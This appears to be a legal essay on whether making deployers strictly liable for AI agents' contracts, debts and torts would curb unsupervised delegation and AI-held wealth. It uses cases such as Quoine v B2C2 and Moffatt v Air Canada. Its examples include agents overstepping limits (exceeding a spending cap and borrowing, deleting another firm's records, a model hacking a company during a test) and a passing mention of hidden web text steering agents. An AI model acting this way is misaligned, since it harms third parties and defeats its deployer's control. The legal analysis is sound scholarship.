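# Strict deployer liability for AI agents' transactions as a barrier to AI-held wealth

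## What the proposal claims and the terms it rests on

Strict deployer liability is a proposed rule of private law for AI agents, meaning software that plans and acts over several steps with little human input, for example to buy goods, make contracts or move money. The deployer is the person or firm that puts an agent to work for its own purposes, as distinct from the developer who built the model. Under the rule, the deployer is fully liable for the agent's contracts, debts and torts, even if it was careful and did not authorise the act. Lawyers usually discuss such rules as a way to compensate people whom agents harm. A further argument is that the rule would keep AI systems from coming to control wealth, because deployers who had to pay for everything their agents did would stop letting them control assets unsupervised.

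A small trading firm might put 200,000 dollars into an account and give an AI agent the login. The firm tells the agent to trade, buy whatever data and computing time it needs, and reinvest what it earns, and no employee checks the trades or purchases beforehand. This is unsupervised delegation, in which an agent has power over assets and no human reviews its decisions before they take effect. A year later, the account may hold 300,000 dollars or 90,000, and the firm's staff may be unable to explain why.

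The agent's control of the 200,000 dollars changes very little in law. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, starts from the position that AI agents are not legal persons. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) describes American law similarly. Under it, an algorithm is property and can neither own property nor legally bind humans to carry out its decisions. The money therefore still belongs to the firm, which can close the account tomorrow. "AI-held wealth" here means assets that an AI system controls in practice, whoever has legal title to them.

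Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, observed that trading programs already moved large sums, but through accounts in the names of people and companies, and that nobody thought of the programs as owners. His larger point was that Bitcoin removes the need for such an account. Whoever has the private key can spend the coins, so a program with a key can take payment from customers and buy its own computing power without a bank.

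Under LoPucki's definition, an algorithm controls a company only if it makes the company's decisions without human participation and its human creator can no longer modify it. The trading firm's agent would not qualify, because the firm can still rewrite its instructions. The wider definition includes the agent, because the money goes where the agent sends it as long as nobody checks. One reason to prefer the wider definition is that the cases LoPucki describes can grow out of ordinary ones like the trading firm's. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), in a passage on leaving property in an AI system's care, warns that the line between managing another's property and holding one's own "can dissolve quickly in practice". Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the example of an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and collects the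 payments. If the record of its owners were lost, the newsletter would keep running as before.

People who worry about AI-held wealth worry about how much AI systems might hold in total. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which AI systems outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, so that even necessities become harder to afford while total output grows. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want the law to create companies that humans own and AI systems run, and they accept that such companies may accumulate resources. They reply that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, quite possibly to the few firms that own the technology, and that governments can tax AI-run companies and redistribute the proceeds. A reader who agrees with them will see less reason for a barrier to AI-held wealth, though whether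 the barrier would work is a separate question.

### Three kinds of obligation and three kinds of liability

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. A debt is a sum of money that one person owes another. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, that causes loss or harm. The trading firm's agent could produce all three in a week. Its order for 30,000 dollars of computing time would be a contract, and the bill that falls due after the supplier delivers would be a debt. If the agent also damages a stranger's property, that may be a tort.

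Suppose that, while collecting prices, the agent gets into a wholesaler's computer system and deletes the customer records, which cost the wholesaler 50,000 dollars to restore. (IMDA mentions a similar accident, in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite safeguards.) The firm and the wholesaler have no contract, so the claim is in tort. Who bears the 50,000 dollars depends on the kind of liability that applies.

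Under fault liability, the wholesaler has to prove that the firm was careless. The usual form is negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a resulting loss that is not too remote from the breach. The claim may succeed if the firm gave the agent far more access than its work required. But if the firm tested and restricted the agent, and the agent still found a way in that nobody had foreseen, the wholesaler probably pays for its own repairs. The lawyers whom IMDA convened singled out this situation, where everyone takes the relevant safeguards and the agent still does harm, for further study.

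Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else. If a human employee in the agent's place carelessly deleted the records in the course of her job, her employer would be liable, even if it had chosen her well and supervised her properly. The wholesaler would still have to show that the employee was at fault. *Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes an employer, who controls the means and methods of the work as well as its goal, from a client who specifies only the result. Such a client is dealing with an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's torts. Vicarious liability fits software awkwardly because there is no second person whose conduct a court could find careless.

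Under strict liability, the wholesaler has to prove only that the firm's agent deleted the records and what the deletion cost. The firm then pays, however careful it was. Some existing law already works this way. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) gives product liability as an example, including the EU's strict rule for AI products released on or after 9 December 2026. But product liability falls mainly on makers and sellers, so it is more a model for strict deployer liability than an instance of it.

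The proposal adopts the strict rule for torts and extends the deployer's responsibility to contracts and debts. "Strict" has a slightly different effect in contract law, because a party that breaks a contract usually owes damages already, whether or not it was careless. The trading firm would lose a different defence, the argument that it never authorised the agent to order the computing time.

### The four premises

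Getting from this rule to less AI-held wealth takes four premises.

1. Attribution: the law can treat the agent's act as the act of a particular person. The test is what agency law and tort law do with an act that nobody authorised, and which company counts as the deployer when one firm built the model, another built the agent and a third put it to work.
2. Payment: that person will pay. The test is whether people who profit from an agent can place a company with few assets between themselves and the claim, and whether courts, insurers or lenders can make them pay regardless.
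3. Changed delegation: the prospect of paying leads deployers to supervise their agents more closely or to entrust them with less. The economics of liability and the experience of other industries bear on this.
4. Less AI-held wealth: when deployers delegate less without supervision, AI systems control fewer assets. The test is what happens to profits that an agent earns without harming anyone, and whether owners respond to liability by giving the agent a separate fund.

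The conclusion depends on all four. If payment fails, the incentive fails too, because a deployer that expects never to pay has no reason to change how it delegates.

The step from delegation to wealth is easier to miss, because strict liability could make deployers more careful without reducing AI-held wealth. The trading firm might respond by capping each order at 5,000 dollars, blocking the agent from other companies' systems and buying insurance. Its expected losses would fall, and the rule would be a success from the wholesaler's point of view, but the agent would still be running the whole 200,000 dollars.

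### Why use an indirect barrier

A government could try to limit AI-held wealth directly. Banning AI systems from owning assets would achieve nothing in the trading firm's case, because the agent already owns nothing, so the ban would have to cover control. Arbel and colleagues read LoPucki as proposing a ban of roughly this kind, on algorithms running businesses.

LoPucki's account shows how hard that would be to police. When he wrote, most American states did not ask who owned the companies they chartered, and a bill to make the people who controlled them identify themselves had been pending in Congress for nine years. Federal law has since begun to require certain businesses to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. But even a perfect register of owners would not show whether any of the trading firm's shareholders reads the agent's trades.

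Liability requires much less information. A court has to establish whose agent deleted the records and how large the loss was, and only after something has gone wrong. Nobody has to list the assets that AI systems control or decide how many minutes of human attention a day count as supervision. The deployer makes that judgement itself, with its own money at stake, and it knows more about its agent than a regulator would.

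Much of the necessary law also exists already. Most of the IMDA group thought that contract and negligence law could, with some adaptation, deal with many cases involving agents, although they expected claimants to struggle with the technical complexity and the number of companies involved. Strict liability would be a bigger step. The same group noted that it could spare victims expensive disputes about who was to blame, but that it "may lead to unscoped liability and moral hazards". Legislation on AI liability is also hard to pass. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records the European Commission's announcement in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposal for an AI Liability Directive. The proposal's appeal is therefore that it needs no new ban, though it would still need some new law.

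### Where the argument comes from

The proposal combines ideas from separate literatures, and most people who write about liability for agents are not trying to limit AI-held wealth. IMDA's group agreed that the main considerations in deciding when to impose liability are accountability, compensation, deterrence and innovation, a list that does not include limiting the wealth AI systems control. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises the work of Lior, who is also concerned with harm and argues for strict liability by analogy with an employer's responsibility for its employees (respondeat superior). She also allows that an agent may have several principals, including both developer and deployer, which is a looser arrangement than a rule that puts all liability on the deployer.

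*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* adds a concern about jobs. If a company were liable for an AI agent as it is for a human employee doing the same task, it could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software's "autonomy", and it might have less reason to replace staff. The paper also revives a rationale for strict product liability from a 1944 opinion by Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court: the manufacturer can insure against the risk of injury and spread the cost across the public. That rationale conflicts with using liability as a barrier to AI-held wealth, because deployers could insure themselves, raise their prices slightly and compensate victims while their agents kept their accounts.

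Writers who worry about software holding wealth tend to propose remedies other than strict deployer liability. LoPucki wants governments to stop competing to sell company charters. Fagan would use property law to let a new owner take possession of an AI system whose old owner nobody can trace.

Xu (2026) states the premise about delegation directly, but regrets it. *The Agent Economy* proposes a blockchain-based system in which agents have their own wallets and trade as the economic peers of humans. One liability model it considers is "sponsor liability", under which an agent's human creator or operator bears full liability for what the agent does. Xu objects that "sponsors will maintain tight control to minimize liability exposure", which would limit what agents could achieve.

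Anyone who wants the barrier would count that objection in the proposal's favour, but it is thin evidence. Xu offers no data or model for the prediction, which takes up part of one sentence in a single-author preprint, and the phrase "creator or operator" does not distinguish the developer from the deployer. The objection shows at most that someone who favours autonomous agents sees full liability as an obstacle to them. Xu would prefer to begin with sponsor liability and move gradually towards insurance and towards stakes that agents post as collateral. Agents need assets to post collateral, so the later stages of that plan would put wealth under their control in order to make them answerable.

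Deployers can minimise their exposure by making an agent hard to trace as well as by controlling it tightly. Arbel and colleagues argue that everyone who makes or uses an AI system would prefer, other things being equal, that its actions were hard to trace back to them. They add that close monitoring can cost more than the agent is worth. Fagan sees a similar temptation in tax, where an owner might obscure its link to a profitable program and keep the benefits. The trading firm, facing a possible 50,000-dollar claim, could pay someone to check the agent's work, or it could prevent the wholesaler from finding out whose agent it was. Xu's prediction holds only if checking is cheaper.

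## When an AI agent's contracts and debts bind the person who deployed it

A supplier that knows whose agent it dealt with still has to show that the agent's promise binds the deployer. Suppose the trading firm tells its agent to spend no more than 10,000 dollars on computing time. The agent finds a supplier that gives discounts for longer commitments and signs a one-year contract for 90,000 dollars. Most of the firm's money is tied up in trades, so the agent pays 10,000 dollars from the firm's account and borrows the remaining 80,000 from an online lender. The firm discovers both deals when the first loan repayment leaves its account, and it doesn't want to honour either of them.

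A court could hold the firm to these deals by treating the agent as a tool, so that whatever the agent signs is the firm's own act. Or it could apply the rules for human agents by analogy and ask what the firm had authorised. The tool approach binds the firm more often.

### The agent as a tool

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which two persons agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Software cannot give that agreement. The Institute therefore says in comment e to section 1.04 that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and classes it as an instrumentality of the person who uses it.

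The firm could reply that nobody there agreed to buy 90,000 dollars of computing time. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every American state has enacted, largely defeats that argument. Under section 14, the parties' programs can form a contract even if no human knew of the programs' actions or reviewed the terms. The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use, which would mean the firm agreed when it switched the agent on.

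UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries may enact. It covers systems whose output varies as well as those that follow fixed rules. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on another procedure.

The firm might rely on the last three words and argue that it used the agent to buy computing time, not to borrow. The official guide to the Model Law offers little support for this argument. Under the guide, the aim is to identify the person with the strongest link to the action, and the relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The trading firm deployed the agent, could change its settings and had the use of the 80,000 dollars. Attribution does not require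 that the firm knew about the loan, and under Article 7 an unexpected outcome is not enough to prevent it.

Attribution only identifies the person behind the act. Other law determines whether that person has to pay, though the guide's starting point is that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces. However, under Article 8, which countries can adopt or leave out, the supplier cannot rely on the agent's order if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it.

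The firm would have trouble meeting either condition. Its 10,000-dollar limit suggests that it did not expect a 90,000-dollar order, but one condition concerns what it could reasonably have expected. Some members of IMDA's working group argued that agents are already known to behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses them might be taken to have accepted the risk. A court that agreed would seldom excuse a deployer. If the supplier signs contracts of this size every week, it also had no reason to think this one odd.

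The Canadian small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, illustrates the tool approach. Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, but its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

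Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 dollars in damages, or 812.02 dollars with interest and fees.

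Moffatt won against Air Canada for negligent misrepresentation, a tort that requires proof of carelessness. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. It did not find a contract for a cheaper ticket, although Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, cite the case as one in which a chatbot "authorized a lower airfare" than the airline's policy allowed. Air Canada also argued its case poorly, never explaining why it should not be responsible for its agents and relying on contract terms that it failed to produce. The decision can be used against a deployer that blames its software, but it does not establish that a careful deployer must honour whatever the software promises.

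### Agency rules by analogy

If a court used agency law instead, it would start with actual authority. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act as it does. Software has no beliefs that a court could examine, so the court would probably ask what a sensible human buyer would have understood from the same instructions. Under that test, an agent given a $10,000 limit would not have actual authority to spend $90,000.

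Vaguer instructions would make the case harder. Riedl and Desai give the example of someone who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail but doesn't name a service. The agent has implied authority to choose one, because no principal can spell out every detail. If the trading firm had simply told its agent to buy the computing time it needed, a discounted one-year contract might well have fallen within the agent's implied authority.

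The supplier can still win if the agent had apparent authority but not actual authority. An agent has apparent authority when the supplier reasonably believes that it may act for the firm, and that belief comes from something the firm itself said or did. If the firm opened an account with the supplier and named the agent as its buyer, for example, a private 10,000-dollar limit would be no defence, because the supplier had no way of knowing about it. But if the agent found the supplier by itself and claimed to have a budget of 100,000 dollars, the firm has a good defence, because an agent can't create apparent authority through its own claims. Cases in between are harder, such as when the firm gave its agent a company email address or a payment card and the supplier inferred from this that the agent had authority.

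The firm could also bind itself afterwards by ratification, which means accepting an unauthorised act once it knows the important facts. It could do this expressly, or by running its own programs on the supplier's machines for a month after finding the contract. This gives a deployer an odd incentive not to check what its agent does, because it can avoid ratifying a contract for as long as it doesn't know about it.

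It is harder to hold the firm to the loan than to the supply contract. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to infer a power to borrow from a power to buy, and the lender may never have heard from anyone at the firm. If the firm had let the agent take out smaller loans from the same lender and repaid them without complaint, the lender could argue apparent authority. Otherwise it might have to settle for restitution, a claim to recover a benefit that the firm has no right to keep. That could return some or all of the 80,000 dollars, but not the interest the agent promised.

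The analogy between human and AI agents fails on personal liability, because an AI agent has none. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a human agent who may spend up to 100 dollars on a delivery spends 150 and has to pay the principal the extra 50. An outsider who relied on the agent's word may also have a claim against her, because a person who contracts on another's behalf normally makes an implied promise that she has the authority to do so. If a court applies the same limits on authority to an AI agent, a supplier that can't hold the firm liable has no one else to sue, which leaves it worse off than if it had dealt with a dishonest human buyer.

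### Mistakes and the programmer's knowledge

Even when an agent's contract would otherwise bind the deployer, the deployer may try to escape it by pleading mistake. The leading case on automated trading is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through software that needed very little human intervention. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, and the supply of orders on its platform thinned out. The platform's software then treated two customers trading with borrowed cryptocurrency as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

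B2C2 had offered that price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had programmed it as a fallback so that the software would have a price even if the order book was empty. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in thirteen trades. The two customers did not have that much bitcoin, so the trades left them with negative balances. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

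Four of the five judges held that the trades were binding and that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them. Both sides' programs had worked as their programmers designed them to. The customers were wrong about how the platform would behave, but that was not a mistake about the terms of the trades. Even if it had been, Quoine would have had to show that B2C2 knew or should have known of it.

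Since no human took part in the trades, the majority examined the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. Quoine had to show that Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and that he acted to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and the majority agreed.

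Judge Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what the computers had done. Boonen's reaction was good evidence of this, because at 6.15 the next morning he had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept every result unconditionally. He would have allowed the trades to be undone, since nobody had yet relied on them and B2C2 stood to gain a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars. He also asked whether Quoine could have had apparent authority to commit a customer to selling bitcoin that the customer did not own, a question the parties had not argued. The trading firm could make a similar argument about its agent's loan.

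The majority framed its test for deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Boonen had chosen the figure of 10 bitcoin, so the court could examine why he chose it. Suppose the computing supplier also uses a language-model agent, which offers capacity worth 9,000 dollars for 90,000, and the trading firm's agent accepts. Nobody wrote that price into a program. One company trained the model, another built the sales agent around it, and the supplier gave it a few lines of instructions. Perhaps none of them imagined the offer, and it is unclear which of them a court should treat as the programmer.

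Asking the agent to explain itself would not solve the problem because, as IMDA points out, an agent's written reasoning may not accurately record how it reached a decision. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a provision on state of mind, under which courts might have looked at how a system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but they left the matter to judges.

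A court that applied the *Quoine* test to such agents anyway would usually hold the deployer to its agent's bad bargain. To escape the contract, the trading firm would have to prove what someone on the supplier's side knew, and there may have been nothing to know. The test would therefore come close to strict liability for contracts, though the judges did not intend this. It would also let the supplier keep a windfall its agent obtained by exploiting other agents' errors, as long as no human had planned it.

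The majority's reasoning partly solves this problem, because it also covers what the person running the program learns before the contract is made. A supplier that notices its agent overcharging other companies' agents, and leaves it running for that reason, would have the relevant knowledge. Mance's approach would cover more of these bargains, and it seems better for agents whose outputs nobody chose. Its drawback, as IMDA notes, is that businesses would be less sure which contracts will stand, because the outcome would depend on a court's view of what was commercially reasonable.

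### When the agent has already paid

Once money has left the account, the deployer may tell its bank that the payment was unauthorised. Consumers have the best chance of getting their money back this way. One of Riedl and Desai's real examples is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

Under Regulation E, the American rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. If the bot had paid from the shopper's bank account, she would have struggled to meet any of these conditions, because the bot is not a person, she had given it the means to pay, and she got the eggs. The regulation also excludes transfers by someone the consumer has given her card or login, until she tells the bank that this person no longer has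 permission. The shopper would have a stronger claim if a fraudster had taken over the bot and sent her money to himself.

In the European Union, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. If a shopper sets a bot a limit of ten euros and it spends thirty, she could argue that she never consented to the payment, while her bank could argue that she consented when she connected the bot to her account. The EU's 2015 payment services directive predates such bots and has no specific rule for software that exceeds its instructions.

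The trading firm cannot use Regulation E, which protects only consumer accounts. For many business transfers, the American Uniform Commercial Code lets a bank treat a payment order as the customer's own if the bank accepted it in good faith after following an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. An agent with the firm's login will normally pass that check, so the firm is already close to strictly liable to the bank for its agent's payments.

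Recent guidance identifies the difficulty but gives no firm rule. In its 2026 paper, IMDA explains that when an agent follows its instructions, a court can treat its act as carrying out the intention of whoever gave them. When the agent departs from its instructions, there may be no human intention behind the act, which IMDA notes matters in settings such as payment authorisation. IMDA also suggests that companies that review their agents' purchases only once a week write a right to reverse purchases within a week into their contracts. The European Law Institute adopted model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for dealings between businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the Institute has not yet approved.

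### What a strict rule would add

Under strict deployer liability, the trading firm could no longer argue in its defence that the agent exceeded its authority or that the order was a mistake. It would owe the supplier and the lender whatever it would have owed if its managing director had signed both contracts, regardless of what it might recover from the agent's vendor.

The supplier would still have to prove that there was a contract and that the firm broke it, and even then it would not automatically collect 90,000 dollars. If the firm cancels on the first day and the supplier resells the capacity at the same price, the supplier has lost very little. The lender, however, could claim the full 80,000 dollars with interest, because it has already handed over its money.

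How much the strict rule changes depends on what the supplier knew when it accepted the order.

| The supplier's position | Agent as a tool | Agency by analogy | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm had named the agent as its buyer and mentioned no limit | Firm liable | Firm liable | Firm liable |
| Only the agent had vouched for its authority | Firm usually liable | Firm not liable unless it ratifies | Firm liable |
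| The firm had told the supplier about the 10,000-dollar limit | Firm probably not liable | Firm not liable unless it ratifies | Firm liable |
| The price was an obvious error | Firm may escape through mistake or Article 8 | Firm may escape through lack of authority or mistake | Firm liable |

In a country that already treats AI agents as tools, the strict rule mainly helps suppliers that had some warning, and they have the weakest claim to sympathy. The rule does more good where courts would otherwise use agency law, because there it also protects suppliers that had no warning but cannot point to anything the deploying firm said or did.

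Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the parties can contract out of the rule. Parties can agree to override UNCITRAL's provisions on both attribution and unexpected actions. IMDA's group expected companies with more bargaining power to use such freedom to disclaim liability, for instance by reserving a right to cancel any contract their agents make. A large deployer could then use a contract to restore the defence that the strict rule had removed, while a small firm buying on a supplier's standard terms could not. To discourage unsupervised delegation, the rule would have to forbid such clauses, at least for the largest deployers.

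### Whether counterparties would stop checking

The main objection to the strict rule is that it would remove the counterparty's reason to check the agent's authority. At present, a supplier that knows of the firm's 10,000-dollar limit and receives an order for 90,000 dollars has good reason to call the firm. Under the strict rule, the supplier would gain nothing by calling and might lose the sale. The online lender would have even less reason to ask questions. A lender to a limited company can charge more for the risk that the company will not repay, but this lender could claim against everything the firm owns, however foolish the agent's decision to borrow.

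Some counterparties would look for agents to exploit. A seller could quote absurd prices to thousands of agents and wait for a few to accept, or hide text in its web pages that steers agents towards the most expensive option. Fraud law would still apply to the worst cases, but the victim would have to prove what the seller did and why. Allowing this exploitation is a poor way to keep assets out of agents' hands, even though it makes unsupervised agents more expensive to own, because the money goes to the sellers who exploit them.

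Defenders of the strict rule can reply that limits on authority can be published and verified. The firm could issue a digitally signed statement that names its agent, lists what it may buy and sets a maximum price. The supplier's system would check the statement before accepting an order, in much less time than a telephone call. Similarly, in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, users sign digital "mandates" that record what an agent may buy and on what conditions, and the other parties to the payment can verify them. Riedl and Desai want e-commerce agents to disclose whom they act for, which a supplier would need to know first. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a duty to disclose information about automated systems, including who deploys them, but left it to other laws.

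The reply works only if the supplier loses something by ignoring the published limit, because a supplier that can still collect on a 90,000-dollar order has no reason to check it. If the supplier cannot collect, exceeded authority is a defence again, although a narrower one than agency law now provides. The sensible compromise is to hold the deployer liable unless it had published a limit that the counterparty could easily have checked. The deployer would then have to decide and publish in advance how much its agent may commit, instead of producing a private instruction after the deal has gone wrong.

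Even with a published limit of 10,000 dollars per order, an agent could place nine orders with nine suppliers, each of which would see an order within the limit. Enforcing a limit on total spending requires someone who can see all the orders. The firm's bank can do this for payments from one account, and it could refuse further payments once the agent had spent 10,000 dollars. But the 80,000 dollars in the example came from outside the account, and if the lender pays the supplier directly, the bank would not see the loan until the first repayment fell due. The firm would therefore have to publish a separate limit on borrowing, and lenders would need a shared record of what the agent had already borrowed.

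## When the deployer answers for an AI agent's torts

A supplier can check an agent's spending limit before accepting an order, but a tort victim usually has no chance to do so before being harmed. The wholesaler that lost 50,000 dollars had no dealings with the trading firm until the firm's agent deleted the wholesaler's customer records. If the firm was careful, the wholesaler needs a rule that makes the firm pay even when it wasn't careless. The usual candidate is respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), which makes employers pay for torts their employees commit at work.

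### What employers answer for

To use the rule, a claimant has to prove that the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee and that she committed a tort within the scope of her employment. The employer is then liable even if it was careful. The employee remains personally liable, but she rarely has enough money to be worth suing.

The main exception is for independent contractors, who choose their own methods. A shop that hires a plumber is not normally liable if he carelessly floods the flat next door, unless the shop chose him carelessly or the work was unusually dangerous.

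Many disputes are about the scope of employment. Under the purpose test, the employee must have been trying, at least in part, to serve her employer. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law takes this approach, and excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An employee who disobeys orders can still be acting within the scope. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, although his employer had told its drivers in writing not to race or obstruct other buses. The company still had to pay, because he was trying to win passengers for it.

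In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn turned some large wheels on the dock wall. The wheels opened valves that let water into the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its supports and hit the wall, and part of the dock sank. The purpose test could not have helped the claimant, because the sailor was plainly not trying to help the Coast Guard.

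Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable anyway. He reasoned that a business cannot fairly deny responsibility for accidents that are characteristic of its activities, and that a crew living aboard a ship will sometimes come back drunk and do damage. But the government would not have had to pay if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, or had recognised the dock's guard as his wife's lover and shot him.

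Friendly based this characteristic-risk test on fairness and doubted that it would prevent accidents. He thought that leaving the loss with the dock's owner might prevent more of them, since the owner could put locks on its valves. His reasoning is therefore not enough to support using liability to change how deployers behave. Lior (2024), by contrast, argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that employers who have to pay will take more care in selecting, training and monitoring their agents. She adds that the rule protects victims when agents cannot pay, which matters more with software because an AI agent has no money of its own.

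### Whether software can be an employee

The trading firm has no employment contract with its agent and pays it no wages, but the wholesaler may still have a claim, because courts can hold organisations liable for the torts of unpaid volunteers whose work they control. A court that wanted to extend this rule to software could also rely on control.

*Acting with AI* applies the control test and reaches the opposite result. In one example, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about 31,000 dollars, for a corporate sponsorship. The man chose the goal, but the agent chose whom to contact and what to offer, so the paper compares the agent to an independent contractor. On this view, liability should usually fall on whoever built the agent without spending caps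 or approval steps. The man would share liability if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make payments.

This reasoning would reward deployers for giving their agents less direction. The less the trading firm told its agent about how to work, the more the agent would look like a contractor and the less the firm would have to pay.

Treating the agent as a contractor also seems to be the weaker reading of the control test, which depends on the employer's right to control the work, whether or not the employer uses it. The trading firm can read the agent's messages, rewrite its instructions or switch it off in the middle of a task, which is more control than any employer has over a person. The contractor exception is tolerable partly because a plumber has his own business, often with insurance, so the neighbour has someone else to sue. If the agent counted as a contractor, the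 wholesaler would have to find a careless developer to sue. Lior would instead define the principal as whoever is best able to influence the agent by monitoring, supervising and guiding it. If several companies fit that description, each would be liable for the whole loss.

A company can also hire a contractor to supervise its AI agent. When one of Meta's models hacked another company during a security test, Meta blamed Irregular, an outside firm that runs such tests, for accidentally giving the model internet access, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* If Irregular was an independent contractor, Meta would not normally be liable for the firm's carelessness. A rule modelled on employment would therefore need to stop deployers from escaping liability by hiring contractors.

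### Whose carelessness counts

The requirement that the employee commit a tort is harder to meet, because the law imposes duties on persons and an AI agent is not one. Weil concludes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that respondeat superior is therefore unavailable for AI agents at present. To apply it, a court or legislature would have to treat the agent as if it were a person and ask whether its act would then have been a tort.

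The pretence works fairly well for deliberate wrongs. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a model that hires a hitman. He argues that a system that pursues goals can have intentions in the sense tort law requires, whether or not it is conscious.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, doubt that current AI agents have intentions as people do, so they worry that rules requiring intention would let people escape liability whenever they used software. They would hold agents to objective standards, for instance by presuming that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. In practice, the duty would rest on the people who design, deploy and use the agents. This approach would spare a judge from having to decide what went on inside the trading firm's agent.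 She could ask what a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the delete command to do.

That still requires someone to define reasonable behaviour for software. Ramakrishnan points out that a model may produce an answer without any process that a court could recognise as weighing the risks. Some scholars would compare the model's error rate with that of competent humans. This might work for a diagnostic model at first, but once nearly all doctors use the same model, it would be compared with itself and could never fall short. The wholesaler would face the same problem if most trading firms collected their prices with the same agent. For general-purpose agents, there may be no sensible comparison. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down. No group of humans does that assistant's job, so there is no human error rate to compare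 with its own.

He also thinks it is a mistake for a court to ask whether the model was careful. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer connected it to an unreliable database. The model may have had good reason to rely on the database, in which case a court that examined only the model's conduct would find no tort. But the developer should be liable if it supplied the database carelessly.

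A claimant could sue on both grounds, but Ramakrishnan believes that adding vicarious liability would distort the choice of precautions. A developer might train its model to refuse suspicious requests because refusals make the model look careful, even if checking users' identities would prevent more harm. A deployer might similarly buy an agent that behaves cautiously in ways a court would notice, even when paying an employee to review the agent's purchases would do more good. This is a good objection to respondeat superior, but not to full strict liability, under which the deployer pays for the harm however careful the agent looked.

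Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, with two changes. Courts would extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. And when a model plainly malfunctions, a jury could find its developer careless without further proof. His main argument for negligence over strict liability is that powerful models benefit many people who never pay the developer, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm might release too little. That argument is much weaker for the trading firm, which keeps most of what its agent earns.

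Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is also sceptical of a new regime because he thinks AI systems largely resemble traditional products. He points out that when it is hard to prove an AI system caused a loss, courts face uncertainty similar to that in medical malpractice cases, where they already decide whether better treatment would have saved a patient. He proposes limited changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. His approach has the advantage of not treating software as an employee, but a careful trading firm that neither made nor sold the agent would probably pay nothing.

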